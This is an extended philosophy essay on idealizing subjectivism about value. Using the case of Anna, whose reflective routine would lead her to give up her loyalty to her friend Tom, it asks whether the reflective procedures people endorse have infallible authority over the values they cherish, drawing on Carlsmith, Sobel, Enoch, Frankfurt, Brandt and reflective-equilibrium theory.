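Subjectivism's basic claim is that value depends on attitudes. On this view, liking, wanting, caring and similar states, which cannot be true or false, determine what is good for the person who has them. A review of David Sobel's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defines subjectivism in roughly these terms. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) makes the same point about well-being that Carlsmith makes with his "and because": the right kind of desire *grounds* a person's good. A well-known objection is that if somebody's attitudes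 coherently favour suffering, or leave that person indifferent to agony on a future Tuesday, a subjectivist may have to accept that the person is making no mistake. Anyone who rejects subjectivism for this reason will treat Anna's routine as evidence at most.

But a person can accept subjectivism without accepting that procedural attitudes are special. Anna's loyalty to Tom and her endorsement of the routine are both attitudes of hers. In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (Wall and Sobel 2025), Steven Wall proposes to distinguish subjectivism by the role it gives to "warrantless" attitudes in grounding well-being. This suggests a dilemma for Anna. If her endorsement has authority because the routine really is a good way to reflect, then the authority comes from the goodness of the routine, and she has brought in the kind of standard that subjectivists wanted to avoid. If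 her endorsement has authority without any such backing, it is hard to see why her loyalty doesn't have the same authority.

People's attitudes also conflict, including their attitudes about procedures. Carlsmith imagines a man named Bob who would set up a different moral parliament depending on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he had read certain books. If someone asked Bob which of these situations best represents his own plan for working out his values, his answer might depend on his breakfast too. Anna may be like this to a lesser degree. After an evening reading about famine relief, she thinks people should set aside everything in which they have a personal stake. On the way home from an old schoolfriend's funeral, she thinks people understand what they owe one another only by remembering what they have been through together. According to the argument, the process she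 endorses has the final authority, but there may be no single process that she endorses.

One could count only the endorsements that people give in good conditions. In Connie Rosati's "two-tier internalism", as Sobel describes it, the desires that count are those a person would have under conditions that the person, at least when sober and aware, finds authoritative. This restriction would disqualify a process Bob endorsed while drunk, but it would not help Anna, who was sober and aware on both evenings.

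The argument depends most on the claim that only procedural attitudes can settle the conflict. They are qualified in one respect, because they are about how to settle such conflicts. Unlike Anna's wish to see Tom, her endorsement of the routine includes an opinion on how she should weigh her wishes against each other. But having an opinion about how to settle a dispute doesn't give anyone the authority to settle it. If two people are arguing over a card game and one proposes a rule for breaking ties, the other can still reject it.

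Other features of Anna's psychology could also settle the conflict, such as which attitude is stronger, which she has held longer, or which more of her other concerns depend on. These are all facts about Anna, so none brings in an outside standard. Sobel reports a related argument by Michael Smith that theories deriving a person's reasons from their desires have no rationale for appealing to second-order desires (desires about one's own desires) rather than to whichever desire is stronger. A defender might reply that strength could settle a conflict for Anna only if she endorsed settling conflicts that way. But that reply assumes that nothing counts without a procedural attitude to support it, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

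Procedural attitudes could settle the conflict without being infallible. A football referee's decision to award a goal can be final and still be wrong, as when a replay later shows that the ball never crossed the line. Anyone who defends infallibility must also claim that no comparable fact could make Anna's endorsement wrong. People who practise meta-reflective equilibrium disagree, because they think the rest of what Anna cares about can show that she endorsed the wrong process.

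Idealizing subjectivists rarely treat endorsement as the final authority. Nearly all of them require the idealized person to know much more than the actual person does, whether or not the actual person values knowing more. Carlsmith points out that some people might endorse a process that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant for good. Others might agree to look at a pattern of whirling pixels that would rewire their values. If endorsement were infallible, these people would be making no mistake. Anyone who insists that these people need to be better informed is putting another standard above the process they endorse.

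A defender can fairly point out that every subjectivist has to treat something about a person as beyond error. Carlsmith agrees, and notes that for a subjectivist, the paperclip robot's built-in instruction determines what is valuable relative to the robot simply because it is there. So having some final authority is not a serious problem for a subjectivist. But the defender still needs to explain why that authority should be a person's procedural attitudes, when the person could instead start from all of their attitudes together.

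### Why attitudes about attitudes should win

The most intuitive case for putting procedural attitudes first is Harriet, who wishes her colleague ill and wishes that she didn't. It seems obvious that a better version of Harriet would lose the malice and keep the wish to be rid of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI system should aim at what humanity would want if, among other things, people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It adds that the extrapolation should proceed as people wish it to. Harriet's wish to be kinder would therefore help determine which version of her counted.

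Carlsmith's objection about priority applies here, since both of the conflicting desires are Harriet's, and it isn't obvious that one should take priority just because it is about the other. We could remove the conflict by getting rid of her malice, or equally by making her comfortable with it.

Carlsmith's question is harder to dismiss when we change what the desires are about. Suppose Martin passes the same homeless man every morning and wants to help him, but he also regards pity as a weakness and wishes he didn't feel it. If higher-order attitudes always override the attitudes they are about, the idealized Martin walks past and feels no pity. This case has the same structure as Harriet's, but few people would find Martin's loss of pity as obvious an improvement as her loss of malice. Much of the appeal of Harriet's case therefore seems to come from our own disapproval of malice. A subjectivist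 can't use that disapproval to explain why Harriet's higher-order wish has authority over her, unless Harriet also disapproves of malice.

Carlsmith raises the same question about coherence. Suppose a person cares a lot about having consistent values, but becoming consistent would require them to drop many of the things they want. Many idealizing subjectivists treat consistency as a hard constraint, so any attitude that doesn't fit has to go. Carlsmith wonders why consistency shouldn't be one value among others, which a person might sacrifice if keeping it meant giving up too much else. He thinks the whole objection may be minor, and that there is more to say in favour of giving coherence a special place, though he doesn't say it in that essay.

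His own example of Francene could serve as a partial defence of coherence. Her preferences run in a circle, and she loses money each time she swaps her holiday tickets around it. She can see that something has gone wrong without valuing coherence for its own sake. But the example shows only that she has a reason to change one of her three preferences, not which one. The defence also doesn't extend to every kind of tension. If Anna believes both that Tom has a special claim on her and that nobody has a special claim on anyone, she contradicts herself. But if she cares about both Tom and strangers and has only one free Sunday, her concerns compete for her time without contradicting each other, so it would be a mistake to make her give one up for the sake of coherence.

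Philosophers have argued at length about whether higher-order attitudes have special authority, though mostly in connection with free will. Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He described a drug addict who wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and who wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last desire a *second-order volition*, meaning a desire that a particular desire move one to act. When this addict gives in, he can truthfully say that the craving moved him against his will, because he has sided with the other desire. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", an addict with the same two desires who does not care which one moves him.

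Frankfurt did not think that every attitude about a desire carries this weight. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving for a drug, to understand patients better, without wanting to take it. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt also allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. His 1971 account is about which desires are truly a person's own. Someone who used it to defend infallible procedural authority would need to add that such desires cannot be mistaken, which is hard to believe if people can form second-order volitions capriciously.

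Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is only another desire. When a person's desires conflict, adding a desire about them adds another competitor and gives none of them a special position. If the addict does not care which of his second-order volitions wins, he seems to be a wanton one level up. Watson's objection is close to Carlsmith's, although Watson was asking what makes an action free and Carlsmith is asking what makes a thing valuable.

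Watson thought the important difference was between desiring something and *valuing* it, which involves judging it worth having or doing. A squash player who has just lost may have a strong urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without thinking it at all worth doing. Watson also observed that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on.

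Watson's distinction explains Harriet's case without giving priority to attitudes about attitudes. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer but doesn't think it would be a good thing, so her malice has much the same standing as the squash player's urge. Anna's loyalty is different because she thinks Tom's welfare is worth her time and money, and when she visits him she is thinking about him, not her own psychology. If an attitude gets its authority from valuing, her loyalty has as good a claim to authority as her endorsement of the routine. An idealizing subjectivist can't accept that valuing is recognizing independent facts about worth, but could still treat valuing as a different sort of attitude from an urge.

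Frankfurt later accepted that a desire does not gain authority just by being higher in the hierarchy. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he gave more importance to making a decisive commitment, which he compared to stopping work on a sum once one is confident that checking it again would give the same answer. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he said that people identify with a desire when they are *satisfied* with it. By this he meant that they have no urge to change how things are, and that they lack this urge because they understand their own condition, not because they have failed to notice it. Satisfaction in this sense does not require another attitude at a higher level.

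This answers Watson's objection about adding more competitors, since satisfaction isn't a further desire. It also fits Harriet's case, since she may be wholly satisfied with her rejection of the malice even if the malice keeps coming back. But it gives Anna's routine very little authority. She was satisfied with the routine while she believed it only corrected her prejudices about foreigners, and she stopped being satisfied when she learned what it would do to her friendship. If a process has authority only while the person has no urge to change it, its authority depends on how the rest of the person responds to it, and a defender of infallibility can't use the process to overrule that response.

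### Whether subjectivists have a reason to idealize at all

The argument for infallible authority depends on the premise that some idealization procedure should determine what is valuable for a person. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, denies that subjectivists have a good reason to use one. He starts with the obvious reason for improving a procedure, which is to make it more likely to give the correct answer. If you want to know the time from your watch, for example, it makes sense to charge the battery. But if the time depended on your watch, so that whatever it showed was correct, you would have no such reason to charge the battery.

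Enoch's example creates a difficulty for Anna. She crosses out opinions in which she has a personal stake because she thinks such stakes distort judgment. That makes sense if there is already something for her to be wrong about. But if the result of her routine defines what is valuable for her, including those opinions would have produced a different definition, not a mistaken one. She can't justify crossing them out as a way of avoiding error and also hold that there is nothing to be wrong about until the routine is complete.

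Enoch considers other reasons a subjectivist might give for idealizing. One is that idealized desires fit our opinions about what is good for people better than actual desires do. He replies that we could construct many theories with the right results, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Another is that we already idealize in ordinary life, since we try to imagine an option vividly before we trust our desire for it. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that value is independent of them and that vivid imagination helps them detect it. He makes an exception for *revisionary* subjectivists, who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement for it. They can more easily keep the habit of idealizing while dropping the assumption behind it. According to Sobel, this exception is quite large, because many prominent defenders of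 idealized desires meant their theories to be revisionary.

Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to give authority to people's actual desires, but the resulting theory is hopeless because people often want things that turn out badly for them. Idealized desires give more plausible results, but only theories on which value does not depend on desire have good reasons to appeal to them.

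Sobel replies that Enoch overlooked a simple reason for subjectivists to idealize. When someone wants an option they misunderstand, they want it as they falsely imagine it to be. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. In a sense, the marriage she wants is not the one she would get. If she accurately understood what each option would be like, including how it would feel to live through it, her desires would respond to the options themselves. Sobel argues that a subjectivist who thinks desires determine a person's good should care most about desires for things as they actually are.

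Sobel compares this with a careful test of which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. They can do all this without knowing which flavour will win or believing that one flavour is the correct favourite. They are trying to find out accurately what each flavour tastes like to this person. Sobel thinks that idealization similarly corrects people's beliefs about their options, and that their desires then determine what is good for them.

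Sobel also doubts that subjectivists idealize to reach answers they have already chosen. Finding out what a fully informed person would want is extremely hard, so anyone trying to rig the results would have picked an easier method. And he rejects Enoch's assumption that actual desires are the natural starting point for a subjectivist. People want their good to engage them and not feel alien, but a visitor who asks a local where to eat isn't alienated from the preferences that the answer will produce. If subjectivists had to give authority to every actual desire, they would have to include desires that a person disowns. Harriet, for example, is more alienated from her present malice than most of us are from what we would want if we knew more.

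Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which he begins by observing that philosophers who base value on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Dorsey has argued that both sides overlook the different roles idealization can play. He believes that subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Sobel's answer works well for ordinary ignorance, such as Alfred's about his robot puppy, but it has limits even there. Sobel once pointed out that nobody could compare all of their possible first kisses with full accuracy, because after the first one they would no longer know what it was like never to have kissed anyone. Still, a person can be much better informed without being perfectly informed, and few people would want their mistakes about the options to determine their good.

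A reflective process such as Anna's does much more than inform her. She could use Sobel's reasoning to justify finding out what a stranger's hunger is like, or what it would be like to grow old having let Tom go. She could not use it to justify preferring the simplest principle, since a simple principle gives her no better idea of what either life would be like. Discarding every opinion she has a personal stake in may give her a worse idea, if some of those opinions reflect what she has learned from years of knowing Tom. Sobel accepts that this reasoning supports an idealization only to the extent that the idealization guarantees an accurate forecast.

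Anna can defend the remaining steps of the routine only by saying that she endorses them. Enoch has questioned this kind of defense too. Robert Noggle suggested that the desires a person identifies with more strongly should carry more authority, and Donald Hubin suggested the same for desires a person has for something for its own sake. Both meant actual desires, not idealized ones. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Enoch asks them why "some desires but not all count", and Anna would have to answer the same question about her endorsement of the routine and her loyalty to Tom.

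## How a cherished value can count against the process

If Anna's endorsement of her routine has no automatic priority over her loyalty to Tom, she can reason from the loyalty to a doubt about the routine. Applied to Anna, Carlsmith's case of a process X that would remove a value Y becomes an argument in five steps:

1. She endorses her routine.
2. The routine would lead her to give up her loyalty to Tom.
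3. She cherishes that loyalty.
4. The prospect of losing it is a reason to doubt the routine's authority.
5. She should weigh that reason against her reasons for endorsing the routine.

The first step places the conflict within Anna's own views, since she could ignore a routine she didn't respect. She has good reasons to respect this one. It freed her from a prejudice about foreigners, makes it harder for her to favour herself, and gives her answers she can explain to other people. But she formed her opinion of the routine before she knew what it implied about friendship, so she has reason to reconsider that opinion.

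The second step is a prediction, which may be uncertain. If the routine has several possible results, Anna knows only that she might lose her loyalty. She might also lose just part of it, so that she still thinks Tom has a claim on her but ranks that claim below a stranger's slightly greater need. A smaller or less likely loss gives her a weaker reason against the routine.

The third step requires more than present enjoyment. A woman who loves playing the cello may learn that she will lose interest by sixty. This need not trouble her if she wants to play only as long as she enjoys it. Anna, by contrast, wants Tom to have a friend who looks out for him, whether or not she still cares about him. If she stops visiting him and doesn't mind, things will have gone worse for Tom by her present values.

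Why the fourth step holds depends on what Anna thinks the routine is for. Suppose she treats it as evidence and is 80 per cent confident that it is a reliable guide to what matters. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a reliable guide would lead her to give up her loyalty, and a 50 per cent chance that an unreliable one would. When she learns where the routine leads, her confidence in it should fall to 44 per cent:

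(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If she had started out 95 per cent confident, her confidence would have fallen only to 79 per cent. The loss is the same in both cases, but whether she should still trust the routine afterwards depends on how strong her other reasons are.

An idealizing subjectivist can't use this calculation, because it assumes an independent fact for the routine to get right. For a subjectivist, the routine's authority comes from Anna's attitudes, which include her loyalty. Once she sees that her loyalty conflicts with the routine, the routine no longer has the undivided support it seemed to have. She then has to decide, without a formula, which of her attitudes she is prepared to stand by, knowing what she would give up for each.

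The loss is not a veto on either view, because it does not by itself show that the routine had no authority. If every cherished value had a veto, reflection could never correct one, even one that deserved to go. People also cherish values that cannot all survive, and any process that resolved such a conflict would then fail. A veto would also make Anna's loyalty immune from criticism, which she has just refused to do for her routine.

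The American philosopher Richard Brandt would have rejected the fourth step. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), quoted in Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, he wrote that holding a normative conviction firmly gives it a status "no better than fiction". He thought that people who seek reflective equilibrium may only be reshuffling their prejudices, and that they should instead step outside their tradition and work out which parts are still justified.

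Brandt's objection has some force if Anna offers her loyalty as evidence, because she then needs reason to think she judges friendship well. It has less force against a subjectivist, who doesn't claim that the loyalty is evidence. It also applies equally to Anna's conviction that her routine is the right way to think about ethics, since she can't rely on the firmness of that conviction if firmness counts for nothing.

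### Three ways of losing a value

How much the loss of a value counts against a process depends on how the loss comes about. The easiest losses to accept come from correcting a factual error. Alfred would have no complaint against an inquiry in which he learned that his puppy was an unfeeling robot. He would still care about the happiness of puppies, and would only stop applying that concern to the robot. Loeb (1995) discusses cases in which fuller information replaces one desire with another, and observes that the later desire seems to reflect progress. Anna would see a change in her desires as progress if it came from finding out that Tom had never been short of money and had lied to her about it for years.

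Few losses are this simple. Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose present attitudes seem mistaken, and thinks Alfred's is basically the only one in which the person just needs a fact to pursue an existing aim. In another, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. She would be learning something about herself, and the cause may still be as worthy as she thought. Losing her passion counts little against the process because she would reject it once she knew its origin. But a nurse who chose the job to please her father, and now does it for her patients' sake, might not reject her devotion on learning how it started. If a process removed it for that reason, she would have a fair complaint.

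A person can also lose a value when a process resolves a conflict. Carlsmith's Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently keep all three, so he can't fault a process merely for making him give one up, but he can object to which one it removes. In the example, he would give up the third if he had to drop one. A process that led him to conclude that he may let the child in front of him drown would make his beliefs just as consistent, but he would have a strong reason to distrust it.

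How strongly the loss counts against the process therefore depends on Giovanni's alternatives. It counts only weakly if every alternative would have been worse by his own standards. It counts more strongly if he could have kept the value by giving up little, as in the invented example where a different set of weights was enough to save it. It counts more strongly still if there was no contradiction to resolve. Anna can care about both Tom and strangers without contradicting herself, so making her choose between them would itself need a justification.

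Losing a value is most suspicious when an influence simply displaces it. If a head injury left Anna indifferent to Tom, she would not have discovered anything about him or about friendship, or settled any conflict among her concerns. If a reflective process changed her in the same way, she would have a very strong reason to reject its authority, at least on the question it had affected.

It is harder to say which influences displace values and which inform people. Carlsmith considers a test on which an influence is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its message. A hypnotist who could as easily have made Anna adore Tom as despise him would fail this test. But so would many ordinary influences, since people brought up elsewhere would have grown attached to a different home town or family. The test would also miss manipulation that works only because of its particular message. And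 a subjectivist can't explain what is wrong with the hypnotist by saying he is an unreliable guide to the truth about value, because subjectivists deny that there is any independent truth about value.

Anna could instead ask whether the explanation of the change includes anything that she, as she is now, would count as a reason. She would count the discovery that Tom had been deceiving her, but not having listened to a particular recording forty times. This test also has limits, because her present sense of what counts as a reason may be too narrow, and reflection might widen it. But the test does not depend on an independent truth about value, so a subjectivist can use it.

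### The novel, the machine and the galaxy-sized mind

Carlsmith's hardest examples are hard largely because it is unclear which kind of loss they involve. In one, reading a novel would turn an altruist into an egoist, and she would lose much of what she lives for. Refusing to read it would go against her habit of not avoiding books, which has served her well but could survive one exception. The novel contains no falsehoods, but that doesn't show that reading it would improve her.

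She could ask a friend who has read the novel what persuaded people. The friend might say the author shows that constant self-sacrifice leaves people too bitter to be of use to anyone. She may already have felt this tension, and the novel might help her resolve it. That answer would not oblige her to become an egoist, but it would weaken her reason to keep the book out of her reflection. If readers can say only that selfishness came to seem splendid, displacement is the better explanation.

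An egoist could reason in the same way about a novel that would make him generous. If he cherishes his freedom from other people's needs, he has a reason to doubt any process that includes the book, because the book would take that freedom away. A realist can say that he is wrong about what matters, but a subjectivist has to admit that the egoist's position has the same structure as the altruist's. The argument protects any value a person cherishes, whether kind or selfish.

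In Carlsmith's second example, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard time in it as the highest good. Someone who now cares more about other things, such as knowledge or friendship, learns that she would change her mind too. Part of the change might be a correction, since she has never felt this degree of bliss. On Sobel's account of idealization, she has good reason to find out what it is like before deciding how much it matters.

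But the machine also sends very strong reward signals to the brain, which might change her priorities without her learning anything. If a single session were enough to show her what the bliss was like, yet each additional session made everything else matter less to her, the later changes would look more like addiction than discovery. Even this would not settle the matter, because Carlsmith stipulates that the machine's effect does not differ in kind from the effects of travel, good food or romantic love. Anyone who rejected every value that reward had strengthened would have to reject most of what people come to love.

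In the third example, Carlsmith argues that a person with "full information" would be more like a god than a well-read human being, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This future self wants a world filled with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that no human concept covers. The future self says this something is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When asked whether it is conscious, he says that the closest short answer is no. The present Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but his future self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

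The present Carlsmith has strong reasons both for and against following his future self's advice. The future self developed from him and knows everything he knows and vastly more. But following the advice would mean giving up the puppies' happiness for something that apparently nobody would experience. He also can't work out how he would lose his preference for the puppies. The change could be a correction as simple as Alfred's, the resolution of a conflict he hasn't noticed, or damage done on the way to becoming so intelligent. The explanation that would distinguish these possibilities uses concepts he doesn't have.

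Carlsmith makes the future self's authority look weaker by comparing that self to a dog given full information, which would also become a godlike mind. Few people would ask that mind whether to have the dog put down, or think that its answer revealed what the dog had really valued. He can't say precisely what makes the human case different.

He trusts a much humbler imaginary adviser more, a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay events with different choices. It isn't much smarter than he is, can't rewrite its own mind, and can't understand anything he couldn't. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. But he starts to lose confidence in its values when he imagines it building civilizations and gradually becoming stranger. On this view, extra knowledge usually gives an adviser more authority, but it adds less as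 the adviser's reasons become harder for the person to follow.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and the honest official

A process that admits only facts and logic might avoid these problems, and Brandt tried to design one. He proposed to test desires by *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person confronts a desire by repeatedly picturing relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt drew on research into therapy, but his method is not the psychological treatment of the same name. The information need not be complete, because Brandt required people to know only what is available to them (Rosati 1995).

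According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt excluded from his procedure four influences that real therapists may use: the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. He wanted to keep other people's values from entering along with the facts. He called a desire *irrational* if it would not survive the procedure, and *rational* if it would survive or if the procedure would produce it. He then proposed that philosophers talk about what people rationally desire instead of what is good.

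If this worked, losing a value through Brandt's procedure would be like Alfred's loss, and would hardly count against the procedure. Allan Gibbard replied that vivid exposure to the facts might corrupt an honest official. To add details of our own, suppose that an official who has always refused bribes starts to picture what the money would buy. Every day he imagines the house by the sea, the better school for his daughter and the end of his debts, all of which it really would buy. Nobody praises bribery, pressures him or rewards him for thinking about it. After some months his reluctance has gone, and he takes the next bribe he is offered.

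On Brandt's definition, the official's aversion to bribes was irrational because it could not withstand vivid awareness of the facts, but most people would say that dwelling on the money corrupted him. He had always known roughly what a bribe could buy, so dwelling on it corrected no important mistake. He may have felt a conflict between his honesty and his wish to provide for his family, but thinking about the money repeatedly weakened his honesty without giving him any reason to rank it lower.

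Brandt could reasonably reply that the official dwelt on only some of the facts, when the procedure requires him to consider all the relevant ones that are available. He should also have pictured the family whose permit he refused because they could not pay, and the colleagues who would stop trusting him. Whether his honesty would then have survived depends on his psychology, since some people find a seaside house easier to imagine than harm to strangers. If his honesty gave way even after balanced exposure, a defender of the procedure would have to say that it was irrational.

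Another critic, Adrian Piper, helps explain why this sounds wrong. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper discusses a passage in which Brandt counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would diminish it. Piper argues that this confuses conditioning, which weakens an association through repetition, with deliberation, in which a person works out whether a consideration supports a conclusion. Piper thinks Brandt's procedure could at most help tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. The official's repeated daydreams fit Piper's description of conditioning, because they change what he wants without helping him judge whether honesty is worth the sacrifice.

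Sennett similarly objects that Brandt considers how a person's desires *would* respond to the facts, but never whether they *should* respond that way. The procedure therefore also gives strange results when desires survive it. Some desires take hold so firmly in childhood that no amount of information can shift them, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational. Sennett points out that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to keep eating, and so would an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. A desire can thus survive or fail the procedure because of how firmly it is held, which shows little about whether it is worth having.

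Brandt's choice of procedure also reflects his values. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper observes that the procedure prioritizes thinking over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. Piper doesn't object, because rational discussion requires some such commitments. But if the choice of procedure already expresses some of a person's values, the person can reasonably compare them with their other values. The official might value self-scrutiny highly and still decide that he values his honesty more than an unlimited exercise in imagining wealth.

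### What a person might decide

Once someone has identified the loss and considered how it would come about, they can respond in at least six ways.

- *Accept the loss.* Carlsmith's Cindy tries to raise people's average well-being. If she learned more about the counterintuitive implications of this aim, she would start trying to raise total well-being instead. She may be sorry to lose a principle that she has lived by, but she can see why she should.
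- *Change the weights.* Anna may decide that her routine gives simplicity too much weight. She can keep the same steps and accept a more complicated principle if it fits more of what she thinks.
- *Limit the process to some questions.* Anna might use the routine to divide a charity's budget but not to decide what she owes her friends. The official could likewise picture his options vividly when choosing a career, and refuse to do so when somebody offers him money.
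- *Hold the value fixed for now.* Anna may be unable to say what is wrong with the routine while remaining more confident in her loyalty. She can go on visiting Tom and return to the question in a year, much as Rawls treated firm convictions as provisional fixed points.
- *Suspend judgment.* Carlsmith might conclude that he can't tell whether his galaxy-sized self has found something precious or gone badly wrong. He would still have to act, and it would make sense to put off creating either world if he could.
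- *Replace the process.* Anna may find that crossing out personal opinions was only one of several faults, and that the routine also handles promises and family badly. She might give it up and start talking through difficult cases with people whose judgment she respects.

The first response suits losses like Alfred's, where the person would thank whoever corrected the mistake. Changing the weights makes more sense when a process has resolved a real conflict but sacrificed too much to do so. When an influence displaces a value, the person will usually want to exclude that influence, which may mean limiting the process or replacing it.

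Of the possible responses, limiting a process is the easiest to abuse, because Anna could exempt any opinion she didn't want to examine. So her reason for the limit should apply to more than the value she wants to save. If she exempts friendship because people learn what they owe their friends by spending years with them, she should also listen to a friend who has known her for years and thinks she owes him more than she gives. Holding a value fixed for now has a similar danger, since this can easily become permanent if she never sets a time to look at it again.

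### Why knowing the result is not enough

All six responses remain open even if Anna can predict exactly what her routine would make her think. If she knows that careful reflection would lead her to give up her loyalty, it may seem that she should save time and give it up today.

It is sometimes sensible to accept a conclusion now because we predict that a process will lead us to it, but the prediction has only as much authority as the process. An accountant who knows that a correct calculation will give a total of £412 can write down £412 without doing the sum, because she already accepts arithmetic as the way to find totals. A man may predict just as accurately that after five drinks he will think himself fit to drive home, but this gives him no reason to think that he will be fit to drive. If anything, it is a reason to hand over his keys before he starts drinking.

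Anna wants to know whether her routine is more like the arithmetic or the drinks. From a perfect forecast, she could learn that she would believe in impartiality and would not miss her old view, but not whether she would have corrected a mistake or lost an understanding she used to have. Carlsmith makes the same point about his own examples. He could accurately predict that he would come out of the experience machine with a new view of what matters, and still not know whether to go in.

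Brandt defines an irrational desire as one that would not survive vivid exposure to the facts, so a correct prediction that a desire would fade under such exposure is enough to show that it is irrational. A person might still hesitate to give the desire up. The honest official, for example, could learn in advance that his honesty would fade under Brandt's procedure, and want to know why before he took any money.

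An idealizing subjectivist might object that Anna is refusing to accept an answer that comes from her own psychology. If the routine is the procedure that determines what is valuable for her, then its result settles the matter, and an accurate prediction of that result is all she needs. But the prediction doesn't show that the routine is that procedure. To show that, she would need reasons to prefer it to the other ways she might reflect, and she has to consider what it would do to her loyalty when weighing them.

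Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. The friend seemed to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values as his own. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject those values, along with the parts of himself that had produced them. Even if he would become such a person under conditions he had thought ideal, he would still have to choose how to respond to that fact about himself.

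## How the second-level test differs from ordinary reflective equilibrium

Anna found a conflict between a conviction about friendship and a rule about how to reflect, and she was willing to revise either. Someone who follows wide reflective equilibrium is supposed to treat every conviction as open to revision, so they may see no need for a second-level test, which assesses the way a person reflects as well as the principles they arrive at. If they are right, meta-reflective equilibrium is only a new name for part of wide reflective equilibrium.

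### Judgments about method

This objection has good support in the literature. In a 1974 address quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls counted "formal and abstract conditions on moral conceptions" among the considered judgments that people bring to reflection. One such condition might be that a moral principle must apply to everyone in the same position. Føllesdal (1985), in *The Theory of Reflective Equilibrium*, goes further by including "second-order judgments" about standards of reasoning, the form principles should take, and "the procedure itself", and he holds that all of them are open to change. He credits Israel Scheffler with a similar view in 1954, which he reads as implying that even the rules for making judgments coherent need a justification and might have to change.

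Føllesdal also says that a principle supports a particular judgment "from above", and that the particular judgments that follow from a principle support it "from below". Second-order judgments get support from below too, from the system of judgments they make possible. If Anna's filter makes possible only a system in which friends have no claim on each other, ordinary reflective equilibrium already lets her count that against the filter.

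Kenneth Walden reaches the same conclusion by a more general route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his suggestion that reflective equilibrium is a negative method, the one left once we decide that we can't set criteria for good reasoning before fully considering the subject. People would then have to settle what counts as justification, or even as consistency, while they reflect. Elgin's presumption in favour of initial commitments could also cover commitments about method. Anna's trust in her routine and her loyalty to Tom would then both have some initial credibility. Scanlon describes wide reflective equilibrium as "a level playing field" on which principles and judgments at every level of generality compete.

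Rawls's practice may be the best evidence for the objection. He argued for his principles of justice using the *original position*, an imagined agreement among people who don't know what place they will have in society. McPherson explains in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that Rawls did not treat this procedure as beyond criticism. If a plausible description of it led to principles with repugnant results, he would have reason to change the description. Anna reasons in the same way when she faults her routine for where it leads.

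Philosophers also judge the steps of reflective equilibrium by their results. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, tests Rawls's rule that only confident judgments should enter the process. He imagines two principles, P and Q, that apply to the same ten cases. He weakly accepts P's answers in all ten and is completely confident of Q's answer in one. The rule would discard all his weak judgments, and Q would win because of a single case. Knight thinks P may well capture his views better, since it does better in nine cases out of ten, and he drops the rule. He rejects a step in the process because of the result it would lead him to, though not to protect a value he cherishes.

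### Using weights and questioning them

Wide reflective equilibrium can include judgments about method, but a person can hold such a judgment without changing the method they are using. In Beisbart and colleagues' formal model, the weights are constants in a formula, and somebody would have to stop the calculation to change them. Suppose we added the sentence "simplicity should count for less" to the pool. The agent might accept it, reach complete agreement between its commitments and its theory, and still give systematicity a weight of 0.55, because nothing in the calculation depends on what the sentence means.

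People are more flexible than the model, and Baumberger and Brun think that people can adjust the weights as they reflect. But people still have to use some weights at each moment, even when questioning the weights themselves. Suppose Anna asks whether she values simplicity too highly. If she answers by looking for the simplest account of all her opinions, including those about simplicity, she is relying on the preference she meant to question. A club has the same problem when it decides whether to replace majority voting with a two-thirds rule, because the members have to vote under one rule or the other.

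A person also cannot choose the weights by looking for the highest score. In the invented example with two end states, A kept Y and B gave it up. B won with a score of 0.905 under the first set of weights, and A won with 0.89 under the second. These scores are on different scales, so the fact that 0.905 is higher is no reason to prefer B. Putting all the weight on faithfulness would give A the maximum score of 1, and putting it all on account would give B the same score, so looking for the highest score would not settle whether to keep Y.

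The person has to compare the two outcomes and the weights that favour each. They might keep Y and accept a less tidy theory, or give up Y because they think a tidier theory is worth the loss. This comparison needs its own standards, which may need checking too. But it is a separate step, and someone could complete a reflective process without taking it.

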